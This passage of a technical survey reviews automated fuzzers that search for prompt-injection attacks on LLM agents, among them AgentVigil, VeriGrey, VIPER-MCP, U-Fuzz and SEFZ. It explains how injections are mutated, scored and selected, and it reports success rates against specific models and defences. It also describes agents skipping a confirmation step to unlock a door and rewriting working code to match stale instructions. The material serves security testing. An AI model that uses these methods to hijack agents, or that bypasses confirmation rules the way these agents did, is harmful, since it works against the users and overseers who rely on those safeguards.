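For seed C, the exploration term is 0.5 × √(ln 21 / 2), or about 0.62. AgentVigil chooses C despite its having the lowest score, because it has barely explored that template. For a crossover, it would combine C and B. Once C has produced one more descendant, its visits rise to three and its UCB value drops to 0.858, just behind B at 0.859. The ranking depends heavily on c, and with c at 0.2, A would have ranked first from the start.

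Wang and colleagues describe this as Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, but AgentVigil compares all seeds at once instead of working down a tree as GPTFuzzer does. It uses the tree only to pass visit counts up to a seed's ancestors.

AgentVigil also differs from ordinary UCB1 in that it scores each seed only once. UCB1 measures an option again each time it is chosen, so the option's average becomes more accurate, whereas a lucky score in AgentVigil stays with the seed for the rest of the search. In one experiment, AgentVigil tested new seeds on a random quarter of the tasks. If that means a quarter of the 142 pairs, each score comes from about 35 runs, and a seed with a true success rate of 60% would score below 52% or above 68% about a third of the time. Some of the score differences that guide the search are therefore noise.

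### What the search added

Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messages, and marks the places where an attacker's text could appear. Code judges each attack by inspecting the final state of the simulated accounts, so the search doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. VWA-adv tests agents that browse websites containing text and images. Some of its attacks try to make the agent misjudge a product's features, such as its colour, and others try to make the agent do something the user did not ask for.

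| | AgentDojo (o3-mini) | VWA-adv (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's handcrafted attacks | 38% | 36% |
| AgentVigil's starting templates | 63% | 54% |
| AgentVigil after the search | 71% | 70% |

The final success rates are nearly double those of the handcrafted attacks. On AgentDojo, the starting templates accounted for 25 of the 33 percentage points of improvement before the search began, and the search added the other 8. On VWA-adv, the templates accounted for 18 of the 34 points and the search added 16.

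The searches were also very small. AgentVigil wrote 30 new injections on AgentDojo, three in each of ten rounds, and 100 on VWA-adv. A selection rule can't help much in ten rounds, and with so few attempts the starting templates are bound to matter more than they did for GPTFuzzer.

Wang and colleagues ran two ablations on AgentDojo. The success rate stopped rising after about four rounds when they replaced the starting templates with the benchmark's handcrafted attacks, and it rose much more slowly when they replaced the scoring and the selection rule with random selection. They conclude that all three components are critical, but because they removed scoring and selection together, we can't tell whether the slower rise came from losing the task bonus, UCB1 or both.

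The headline comparison probably overstates the advantage over handcrafted attacks:

- In the tests on new tasks, Wang and colleagues took AgentVigil's five best injections and counted a task as solved if any of them worked. They don't say how many attempts the handcrafted attacks had.
- The 70% on VWA-adv seems to count every seed tried during the search. For the selected injections on the same tasks, the paper's results table gives 60%.
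- The main AgentDojo experiment used an experimental version of o3-mini. On the version from January 2025, AgentVigil reached 72% and the handcrafted attacks 50%, so the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

The injections succeeded on 65% of AgentDojo tasks that the search had not used, compared with 34% for the handcrafted attacks, and on 59% of such tasks in VWA-adv, compared with 44%. They transferred unevenly to other models. On AgentDojo's original tasks, they matched the handcrafted attacks against GPT-4o (22% for both) but did worse against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3% compared with 12%).

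AgentVigil's success rate fell greatly when the agent's software repeated the user's request after every tool call. With this simple defence, its injections worked on only 12% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 21% for handcrafted attacks. But the search had run against an undefended agent, so a developer who wants to know how well a defence works would have to rerun the search with the defence in place.

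### Automated searches on newer models

Both target models are long out of date. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) ran an adapted version of a different search, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), on AgentDojo, with GPT-5 as one of the targets. One language model writes injections, and another rates the agent's first response from 1 to 10 by how willing the agent seems to comply. The first model receives this rating, the agent's reply and its tool calls before it tries again. The search keeps the highest-rated injections and branches out from them. An agent that nearly complies gets a higher rating than one that ignores the text, so this search gets more guidance from failed attempts than AgentVigil's does.

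Hofer and colleagues used 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks, ran four independent searches, and tested each resulting injection six times. Injections tailored to a single pair succeeded in 4.5% of runs on GPT-5, and general-purpose ones in 4.7%. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, both kinds succeeded in about 45% of runs. With four attempts, the general-purpose injections succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs for GPT-5. This 30% is more comparable to AgentVigil's results, which also count a task as solved if any of several injections works. It is less than half of AgentVigil's 71%, although the tasks and the search also differ.

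The ratings were unreliable on GPT-5. The model that assigned them recognised every successful attack, but only 29% of the attacks it marked as successful had worked. Having many false alarms also makes a judge unsuitable for a fuzzer. Because TAP stops once the average rating passes a threshold, it can stop at an injection that doesn't work. Hofer and colleagues suggest that a better-calibrated judge could make the search much more effective.

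They also tested a method that uses the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output. The same method with random substitutions did at least as well, with a success rate of about 33% against 25% on two groups of tasks. More detailed feedback therefore doesn't help much unless it predicts what the agent will do.

The model that writes the injections can matter more than the search. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write them, the success rate of general-purpose injections against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues argue that small models such as Llama-3-8B are good enough for AgentVigil's rewriting. That may be true when the starting templates work well, but it seems doubtful when the target resists nearly all of them.

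Some newer models are still easy to attack. *IterInject* (2026) reports a search that refines each injection using feedback from earlier attempts. Out of 248 cases per model, it succeeded in 86 on GLM-5.1 (35%), 150 on MiniMax-M2.7 (60%), 162 on Qwen3.5-27B (65%) and 237 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (96%). Unlike in AgentVigil, nearly all the successes seem to come from the search, since 616 of the 635 went beyond what the starting seeds achieved alone.

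However, the figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are not quite consistent. The average first success came at attempt 1.62, counting the starting seed as the first attempt. If 229 of the 237 successes had come after the seed, the average would be at least 1.97. The baseline may come from a separate run, so the exact contribution of the search is uncertain.

The strongest closed models are far more resistant. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, on which a single attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any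 of 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser tests. These results come from Anthropic, whose own model scored best, and they don't show what a new search aimed at Opus 5 would find.

Developers are also hard to compare because they publish different tests. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of use with Opus 4.8, OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.5 that covered only connectors and known attacks, and Google had published none for Gemini 3.

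Any success rate also depends on which attacks the testers use and how many attempts they allow. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time. But in a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, a single attempt on the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would almost always succeed, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others.

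AgentVigil's success rates of around 70% therefore no longer describe the most robust models, though similar or higher rates still occur on others. Low success rates also make the search less effective. If an injection works 0.2% of the time, 35 runs will all fail 93% of the time. Nearly every seed would then score zero, and UCB1 would mostly spread its visits evenly. A search against such a model needs a signal that also captures partial progress, such as the sequence of tool calls that VeriGrey records.

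## Tool-call sequences as a substitute for coverage: VeriGrey

An agent's tool calls can show partial progress that AgentVigil's success rates don't capture. Suppose an attacker injects text telling an agent to email a contract to a stranger. An agent that searches for the contract but can't find it has come closer to complying than one that ignores the text, and the search appears in the log of tool calls.

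VeriGrey, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, uses this log where AFL uses branches. It keeps an injection as a seed if it leads to a sequence of tool calls that no earlier run produced, even if the attack failed. Zhang and colleagues argue that these sequences are the natural counterpart of code branches because they reflect the agent's behaviour.

### How VeriGrey works

VeriGrey is for developers who want to test their own agents, so it assumes that the tester can run the agent repeatedly and add a little code to it. Each campaign has one user task and a list of goals that an attacker might have. It proceeds as follows:

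1. **Instrument the tools.** VeriGrey wraps every tool in a logging layer. When the agent calls a tool, the layer records the tool's name and arguments, appends the record to the run's sequence, and then runs the tool as usual. In Python this takes one added line wherever the agent's code defines a tool.
2. **Run the starting seeds.** There is one seed for each of the attacker's goals, all built from the same fixed template. VeriGrey places each seed in a tool response, runs the agent and stores the resulting sequence in a database.
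3. **Choose a seed and its energy.** VeriGrey takes a seed from the queue and decides how many variants to make from it. In fuzzing, this number is the seed's energy.
4. **Mutate.** A language model receives the old injection, the attacker's goal, a guess at the user's task and the tool calls that the old injection led to. It then writes a new injection that ties the unwanted task to the user's own task.
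5. **Run the agent** once with the new injection.
6. **Test for success.** If a program finds that the agent achieved the attacker's goal, VeriGrey saves the injection as a vulnerability.
7. **Test for novelty.** If the attack failed, VeriGrey looks for the run's sequence in the database. If the sequence is not there, the injection joins the queue. Otherwise VeriGrey discards it.

Steps 3 to 7 repeat until the agent has achieved every goal at least once or the budget runs out.

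A seed's energy is the number of these statements that are true of its run:

- It called a tool that no earlier run had called.
- It contained a new transition, meaning that one tool directly followed another for the first time.
- Its whole sequence was new.

An injection that passed the novelty test has a new sequence by definition, so it gets at least one variant, and no seed gets more than three. A new tool nearly always creates a new transition too, so in practice a seed gets three variants for a new tool, two for a new transition between known tools, and one for a new sequence of known transitions.

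Here is an invented example. The user asks for a summary of today's email, and the attacker wants the agent to send out the contract. The starting seed had no effect, so the database contains only the sequence `read_inbox`. VeriGrey then tries three new injections:

| Injection | Tool calls | Attack succeeded | Sequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `read_inbox` | No | Already seen | Discarded |
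| B | `read_inbox`, `search_files` | No | New, with a new tool | Kept, energy 3 |
| C | `read_inbox`, `read_inbox` | No | New, with a new transition | Kept, energy 2 |

A fuzzer that kept only successful injections would discard all three, and AgentVigil would score them all zero. VeriGrey keeps B and makes three variants of it, one of which might tell the agent where to find the contract. But it also keeps C, where the agent merely read the inbox twice, perhaps by chance.

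All goals in the campaign share one database, so a sequence that represents progress towards one goal counts as old if an injection for another goal has already produced it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Zhang and colleagues ran one campaign for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, each limited to 100 agent runs. A campaign had 8.7 attacker goals on average, which leaves about 11 runs per goal. They measured the share of goals that the agent carried out at least once during the campaign.

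| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The paper's headline figure of "33% additional efficacy" is a gain of 33 percentage points over the baseline on GPT-4.1, where VeriGrey achieved 88% more goals than the baseline. The gains on the other two models were 10.6 and 14.1 points. All three models are well behind the current frontier.

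AgentVigil's code was not public at the time, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a weaker black-box fuzzer inspired by it to use as the baseline. It adds every new injection to the queue and mutates each one once, without AgentVigil's scores or its rule for favouring promising seeds. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether tool-call sequences guide a search better than success rates do.

VeriGrey also differs from the baseline in how it writes injections. Zhang and colleagues switched off the feedback and the new mutation operator separately, with GPT-4.1 as the model. Together with the baseline, this gives four combinations:

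| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewriting | 37.7% | 44.0% |
| Rewriting tied to the user's task | 59.6% | 70.7% |

(The paper gives the loss from removing the new operator as 25.8 points, which would make the 44.0% figure 44.9%.)

Most of VeriGrey's advantage comes from how it writes injections. The new operator added 22 points without feedback and 27 with it, while feedback added 6 points with ordinary rewriting and 11 with the operator. These are rough estimates because the baseline may use a slightly different rewriting prompt from the version of VeriGrey without the operator.

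The feedback helped most with hard goals, some of which require many steps. Switching it off lowered the success rate from 43.3% to 21.6% on hard goals, from 30.1% to 20.2% on medium ones and from 88.1% to 79.1% on easy ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the feedback favours injections that lead to long and complex sequences, which goals with many steps need.

It isn't clear which part of the feedback helped. Without feedback, VeriGrey keeps every injection and gives each the same energy. Zhang and colleagues also say that this version uses no feedback from tool calls, so the model that writes injections is presumably no longer told what the agent did. Some of the 11 points may come from giving that model a better account of the last failure rather than from the novelty test. Testing a version that kept the account but removed the novelty test would settle this.

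Zhang and colleagues ran both fuzzers against agents with defences on a random third of the user tasks. One defence, which had greatly weakened AgentVigil's injections, repeats the user's request after each tool call. It lowered the baseline's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. Both fuzzers searched with the defence in place, so VeriGrey's resilience probably comes from linking its injections to the user's task.

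The best defence was a filter that has a language model list the tools the user's task needs and blocks all others. It reduced VeriGrey's success rate to 17.4%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 81.7% of user tasks with the filter and 85.0% without it. A classifier that stops the agent when it detects an injection lowered VeriGrey's success rate to 21.6%, but it also cut task completion in the absence of attacks to 50.4%.

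### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues also tested two widely used agents. In the Gemini CLI test, the user asked the agent to fix a real bug in Django, a web framework, and then run a security scan with a tool the attacker controlled. The researchers set ten attacker goals, five easy and five hard, and allowed 50 runs for each group. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and could take any action without asking permission.

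Without the tool filter, VeriGrey achieved nine goals and the baseline six. With the filter on, VeriGrey achieved five and the baseline three. These samples are very small. Without the filter, the methods differed on only three goals, and VeriGrey achieved all three. If the methods were equally good, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the same method achieved all three.

One of the attacker's three goals, obtaining login keys from the user's home directory, shows the purpose of the feedback. The agent twice tried to comply and failed, but each attempt used a new shell command, and a later attempt succeeded.

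Both methods also failed at another hard goal, which required the agent to install a missing program first. None of the injections led it to do so, and novelty feedback can reward a useful step only after the agent has taken it.

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that users extend with skills. Zhang and colleagues started with 74 skills that security scanners had flagged, chose ten whose harmful behaviour would be visible in the agent's actions, and wrote a check for each. The agent followed the malicious instructions in only one of the ten original skills, whichever model it used. VeriGrey then rewrote the skills, with up to 20 runs for each. The agent followed the instructions in all ten rewritten skills with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

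This shows that a model's resistance to an attack as originally written is weak evidence that it will resist a rewritten one. It doesn't show that tool-call feedback helps, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version without feedback on OpenClaw. Eight of the ten skills also used the same kind of attack, which tries to get the agent to install a malicious package.

### New sequences from unchanged inputs

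An agent can make different tool calls each time it runs on the same input, so a new sequence may not be caused by the new injection. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured this variation in 8,000 runs. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, using tools to search for and retrieve documents. On average, the ten runs of a question produced 2.3 different action sequences with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B.

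If a fuzzer ran one of these unchanged questions ten times, the first sequence would always be new. On average, between 1.3 and 3.2 of the other nine runs (14% to 36%) would also count as discoveries. In Yagubyan's experiments, which compared only tool names, the averages ranged from 1.6 distinct sequences per ten runs for GPT-4.1 to 3.3 for Llama 3.3, or 7% to 26% of the runs after the first. The rate would fall over a campaign as the common variations entered the database.

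VeriGrey does not correct for this. It runs each injection once and accepts whatever sequence results. The ablation suggests that the signal is useful despite the noise, at least on AgentDojo, but the queue probably contains some injections like C.

Running each injection three times would limit a 100-run budget to 33 injections, or about four per goal, and would still give only a rough estimate of how often an injection produces a given sequence. Bhardwaj (2026) calculates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs of a single scenario at conventional error rates. VeriGrey's budget for an entire campaign is 100 runs.

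A precaution that uses less of the budget would be to run the user's task ten times without injection before the search, and store all the resulting sequences. The database would then already contain the agent's ordinary variations. These runs would take only a tenth of the budget, but they wouldn't remove the variation that injections introduce.

### Arguments and wrong answers

VeriGrey's log records tool names and arguments, and Zhang and colleagues say that the two together form the label of a call. Read literally, this means that two sequences match only if all their arguments match. But Zhang and colleagues explain the method by which tools the agent calls and in what order, and "new tool" in the energy rule most naturally means a new name. The results depend on whether arguments are part of the label.

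If VeriGrey compares only tool names, it can't distinguish a harmless shell command from a dangerous one. Gemini CLI runs all shell commands through a single tool, so the new commands in the search for login keys would all have counted as the same tool call.

If sequences include arguments, the novelty test can detect these differences, but it also counts trivial ones, such as a slight change in the wording of an email. Given how much arguments varied in Yagubyan's experiments, the test might accept nearly every run.

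The best level of detail seems to depend on the tools. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times on each task and tested how well agreement between runs predicted success. They used AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen successful task above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUROC was 0.811 when they compared names and arguments and 0.794 when they compared only names.

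Arguments mattered most in ALFWorld, a simulated household. There, 41% to 60% of steps were the command `go to`, and the argument gave the destination. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, names alone did slightly better. Agents there used 173 to 227 different API functions, so the name was enough to tell most of what an agent was doing. A shell tool resembles `go to`, because nearly all the information is in its argument. A fuzzer could therefore compare the arguments that determine what an action does, such as file paths, recipients and dates, and ignore free text.

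Comparing tool calls cannot detect a wrong answer that leaves the calls unchanged. Mehta found that 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, had a wrong majority answer even though the ten runs produced at most two different action sequences. These cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors.

This matters less for VeriGrey than for silent faults. VeriGrey's attackers mostly want the agent to act, which requires a tool call, whereas the harm from a silent fault may lie entirely in what the agent tells the user. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* suggests measuring coverage of memory states and side effects as well as tool use. That would reveal some harm that tool calls don't show, but not a false statement in the final answer.

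### Long tasks

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task. With ten tools, there are 100,000 sequences of five calls and 10²⁰ of twenty. Almost every run of a long task is therefore likely to produce a new sequence, and VeriGrey would then keep nearly every failed injection, as its version without feedback does. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) raises a similar concern about test coverage in general. It reports that researchers have recently moved from trying to cover all possible actions to checking that tests exercise an agent's declared workflows and access rules.

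Ma and colleagues provide some evidence that whole sequences stop being informative. In AppWorld, counting distinct sequences across ten runs predicted success no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.53 for the three models. Comparing only the types of action the agent used, ignoring order, gave 0.88, 0.84 and 0.72. The opposite happened in WebShop, a short shopping task, where the types of action were useless (0.50 for every model) because the steps hardly vary. Predicting success differs from guiding a fuzzer, but a measure that can't separate reliable from unreliable behaviour is unlikely to provide good feedback.

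AFL avoids this problem by keeping an input that produces a new transition, but not one that only takes a new route through familiar transitions. VeriGrey uses transitions only to set energy, which partly helps because an injection that leads to a new tool gets up to three times as many variants as one that merely rearranges familiar calls. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss what happens when almost every sequence is new. If the novelty test also required a new transition, ten tools would give at most 100 new pairs of calls to discover, and chance rearrangements would matter much less. But the search could then run out of new transitions before it achieved a goal with many steps.

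*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) uses an even coarser measure. It represents a multi-agent system as a graph and counts which agents a test reaches, which permitted and forbidden tools each agent tries to use, and which agents pass work to one another. A developer can list everything to be covered in advance. Tracking forbidden tools is especially useful for security tests, since an attempt to call one is a warning sign even if the system blocks it. But this measure, like Bhardwaj's measure of tool coverage, can't distinguish two uses of the same permitted tool.

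Another option is to compare what agents do in the same situation. Ma and colleagues merge equivalent states from different runs into one graph, where actions link the states. In one ALFWorld task, ten successful runs contained 60 actions, which merged into 11 states and 14 distinct links. Half the runs began by looking around and half went straight to a countertop, but all ten later reached the same place and took the same actions from there. If a fuzzer compared whole sequences, the early difference would make it count these as different runs. It could instead count a new action in a known state as a discovery, although Ma and colleagues did not test this, and someone would have to define which states are equivalent in each environment.

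### Graded progress: VIPER-MCP

A new tool-call sequence shows that the agent did something different, but not that it came closer to the attacker's goal. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures progress towards a known target to find security flaws in the code of MCP servers. The fuzzer reaches these flaws through the agent, by varying the text that the agent receives as a request.

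VIPER-MCP first analyses the server's code for paths along which a tool's argument could reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs shell commands. It then searches for a request that makes an agent call that tool and pass on a harmful value intact. After each run, a language model gives two scores from 0 to 10:

- **Structure score:** how close the agent came to calling the intended tool.
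- **Parameter score:** how far the value travelled towards the dangerous function, and whether it arrived in a harmful form.

The judge receives the agent's tool calls, the requests that reached the server, and a log from code attached to the dangerous functions. A seed's fitness is the sum of the two scores, minus penalties that grow by 0.5 each time VIPER-MCP selects that seed or another aimed at the same flaw. VIPER-MCP picks the next seed at random from the five fittest, weighting each by its fitness minus the lowest fitness in the pool, plus one. If three seeds have fitness 14, 9 and 6, their weights are 9, 4 and 1, so VIPER-MCP picks them 64%, 29% and 7% of the time.

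The scores also help determine what to change. If the agent called the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites the framing of the request. If it called the right tool but the value did not reach the dangerous function intact, VIPER-MCP keeps the framing and changes the value. In one case, the agent called the right tool in the first round but kept rewriting the suspicious value into a harmless one. The original value did not reach the dangerous function until the seventh round. If VeriGrey compared only tool names, it would have found nothing new in those rounds.

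Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 server repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. They also tested VIPER-MCP on 130 servers with known flaws, and it triggered a flaw in 120 of them. Choosing seeds at random instead of by fitness reduced the number to 77. The fitness scores seem to help considerably, but the comparison favours the full system, because 67 of the 130 servers were added to the set only after VIPER-MCP had found their flaws. If it triggered flaws in all 67 again, it triggered flaws in 53 of the other 63.

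Results also depended on the models behind the search. Sun and colleagues tried five models in the supporting roles, which include writing requests and scoring runs, and paired each with five agent models. With GPT-5.4-mini in the supporting roles, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 servers, depending on the agent. The count fell to 20 to 29 with Qwen3-235B and to at most two with Claude Haiku 4.5, because Haiku refused to write attacks. Each model filled all the supporting roles at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of scoring from the effect of writing requests.

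In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, false alarms on GPT-5 showed that a language model's grades can mislead a search. VIPER-MCP's judge has better evidence, since the log records whether a value reached the dangerous function. Ordinary code could probably do much of the grading, and Sun and colleagues say they derived the judge's instructions from an earlier set of rules. The main limitation is that such a grading scale requires a known target. VIPER-MCP can measure the distance to a flaw that its code analysis has identified, whereas VeriGrey's novelty test can also reward behaviour nobody thought to look for.

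### Probabilities, gradients and stated confidence

A model's output probabilities could in principle show progress before the agent's actions do. If an injection raised the chance of a dangerous tool call from one in a million to one in a thousand, nearly every run would still look the same, but the probabilities would show the change.

Researchers have tried related signals on agents, but the gradients that Hofer and colleagues used did no better than random substitutions, and TAI3 takes its token probabilities from a separate model rather than the agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes neuron-based measures as imperfect and hard to interpret for language models. Mehta notes that uncertainty about individual tokens can miss disagreement about the plan, as when two runs reach the same answer through different tools.

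A tester who can't see the probabilities can ask the agent how confident it is, but the evidence for this method is mixed. When Mehta used stated confidence to predict failure, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.55 for three models, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for agreement between runs. Ma and colleagues obtained an average of 0.77 on other tasks and models, higher than every measure of agreement they tested except their own. Stated confidence needs only one run, which would suit a fuzzer that can make few runs, but neither study tested it on agents reading hostile or corrupted tool responses.

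## Memory, skill files and other stored text: U-Fuzz and SEFZ

An agent usually reads a tool response only in the run that produced it. Stored text, such as saved notes, project documents and skill files, persists across tasks. It can become false over time even if no one tampers with it. It may also contain rules the agent should follow, as well as facts.

Outdated rules are a particular problem. Many software projects keep a file called AGENTS.md with standing instructions for coding agents, and the code often changes after the file is written. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines three real cases in which such a file still gave a path that a later code change had moved. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tests what agents do when the file and the code disagree. Claude Code followed the existing code in 7.5% of its choices and OpenAI's Codex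 CLI in 0.8%. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the setup raised the share of choices that followed the code to 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex CLI.

A tester has to decide in advance what counts as correct when stored text conflicts with something else. U-Fuzz and SEFZ, two fuzzers from 2026, both treat the stored text as correct, so they can show that an agent misused a record or broke a rule, but not that the record or rule was wrong.

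### Correct memories, wrongly used

A memory system saves records from past conversations. When a new request arrives, the system searches these records and passes the best matches to the model. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies failures that occur even when every record is correct. For example, two wordings of the same question may retrieve different records, or a user's old address may rank above the new one.

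Their fuzzer, U-Fuzz, starts from seeds that each pair a memory state with a question. Each mutation changes either the question or the memory, so the tester knows which change made the difference. It has three operators for questions and three for memory:

| Operator | What changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving | The wording of the question | The answer stays the same |
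| Target-changing | The person, attribute or time in question | The agent answers for the new target |
| Unsupported | The question, to one that memory can't answer | The agent gives no factual answer |
| Update | A stored fact gets a newer value | The agent uses the new value |
| Deletion | A stored fact disappears | The agent stops using it |
| Unrelated change | Another part of memory | The answer stays the same |

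U-Fuzz checks that each mutant is valid before running it. For a reworded question, it checks that the person and attribute are unchanged. For a deletion, it inspects the memory or the memory system's log to confirm the deletion. It never asks the agent whether it has forgotten the fact, because that would use the behaviour under test to validate the test.

### Counting mutation obligations

There are endless ways to word a question, so no fuzzer can try them all. U-Fuzz instead makes a finite list of mutation obligations, each consisting of a seed, an operator and a concrete target. Suppose a travel assistant's memory contains three records:

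- Dana's home airport is Boston.
- Dana prefers aisle seats.
- Omar's home airport is Denver.

The seed question is "What is Dana's home airport?" The tester also knows that the memory doesn't contain Dana's frequent-flyer number. If we count the wording of the question as a single target and use only existing records for unrelated changes, this seed has eight obligations:

| Operator | Targets | Obligations |
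|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving | The wording | 1 |
| Target-changing | Dana becomes Omar; home airport becomes seat preference | 2 |
| Unsupported | Home airport becomes frequent-flyer number | 1 |
| Update | Dana's airport | 1 |
| Deletion | Dana's airport | 1 |
| Unrelated change | Dana's seat preference; Omar's airport | 2 |

Mutation coverage is the share of obligations for which U-Fuzz has run at least one valid mutant. If the memory system offers no way to confirm a deletion, U-Fuzz can't validate the deletion mutant, so coverage stops at 7/8. More rewordings of the question would not raise it. U-Fuzz tries each uncovered obligation up to a fixed number of times before it makes extra variants of the others.

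Coverage applies to one round of the search. When the round ends, the mutants that U-Fuzz kept become seeds with their own obligations. For example, if U-Fuzz keeps "What is Omar's home airport?", it has a second set of obligations to cover in the next round.

### What U-Fuzz found

U-Fuzz keeps a mutant if it makes the memory system retrieve a new ranked list of records. The mutant gets higher priority if the list includes a record that no earlier mutant in the round had retrieved. Rewordings that change the ranking a lot also get higher priority.

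Unlike AgentVigil, U-Fuzz doesn't use its verdicts on failures to guide the search. A poor judge therefore can't misdirect the search, but U-Fuzz also doesn't favor mutants that have exposed a failure.

Meng and colleagues tested four memory systems on long conversation histories from two benchmarks. Each fuzzer had 8,000 runs per system on the first benchmark, LoCoMo. The table gives the average number of distinct failures over three repetitions.

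| Method | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 12.7 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Language model writes and selects mutants | 22.0 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 26.0 |
| Language model predicts which mutants will fail | 23.3 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| Guided only by newly retrieved records | 27.7 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| U-Fuzz, question changes only | 33.0 | 57.0 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
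| U-Fuzz, memory changes only | 27.0 | 48.3 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| U-Fuzz | 45.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 |

U-Fuzz found 1.6 to 2.1 times as many failures as the best baseline for each system. In 4,000 runs on the second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, it found 1.5 to 1.7 times as many.

The most informative comparison is with the fourth baseline, a fuzzer that tries to retrieve as many records as possible, much as a conventional fuzzer tries to reach new code. On Graphiti, the baseline retrieved 47% of the records at least once and U-Fuzz retrieved 46%, yet U-Fuzz found about twice as many failures. Retrieving a record once therefore seems to be weak evidence that the agent will find and use it when the question or the memory changes.

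The failure counts are hard to interpret. The paper doesn't define when two failures are the same, so several could have a single cause. Some may also be harmless. If the assistant retrieves both of Dana's airports after an update and the old one ranks first, U-Fuzz records a failure even if the assistant tells Dana the right one.

Removing any one of the six operators lowered the number of failures found. Updates and deletions mattered more on Graphiti, which stores memory as a graph, than on Mem0. But Meng and colleagues didn't test a version of U-Fuzz without the list of obligations, so we can't tell how much the list contributed.

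U-Fuzz was also tested on two of the systems with the retrieved records hidden from it. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 2,000 runs for each combination. In this setting, U-Fuzz kept mutants that led to final answers unlike earlier ones, and it still found more failures than random mutation or an unguided language model. Without the records, though, a tester can't tell whether the system retrieved the wrong record or the model misused the right one.

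### Skill files as specifications

VeriGrey rewrote malicious skills to test whether agents would follow them. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested skills without assuming any attacker, using SEFZ, a fuzzer they released in May. Skill files often contain safety rules, or guardrails, such as "always confirm with the user before locking or unlocking." SEFZ leaves the file unchanged, varies the user's messages and checks whether the agent breaks the file's rules.

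For one smart-home skill, the message "Unlock the front door" was enough to make the agent bypass the confirmation check. The skill's script requires confirmation through a keyboard prompt, but an agent has no keyboard, and when the prompt fails, the script continues as if the user had agreed. The skill also includes a general-purpose command that skips the check, and the agent used that command. After Li and colleagues reported the problem, the marketplace temporarily hid the skill.

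SEFZ has 16 mutation operators in four families:

- **Confirmation weakening** replaces a clear "yes" with vaguer agreement.
- **Precondition skipping** adds urgency or a claim of authority, so that a required step seems unnecessary or already done.
- **Action reframing** describes a restricted action in different words.
- **Resource redirection** chooses a destination or value close to a limit in the rules.

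SEFZ excludes messages that try to override the agent's instructions, because it is meant to simulate ordinary users. Some of the resulting violations are debatable. For example, if a rule requires an explicit "yes" and the user replies "Whatever, just go ahead", most people would call that consent, but the reply doesn't satisfy the rule.

### Checking the log against the rules

To check a rule automatically, SEFZ turns it into a forbidden path through the log of the agent's actions:

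1. A language model reads the rule and fills in a short form, which records the guarded action and what must happen before it.
2. Ordinary code turns the form into a pattern, such as a user's request leading to a deletion with no confirmation in between.
3. SEFZ runs the agent in a sandbox with simulated side effects, and logs its tool calls, the resources it uses and any requests for confirmation.
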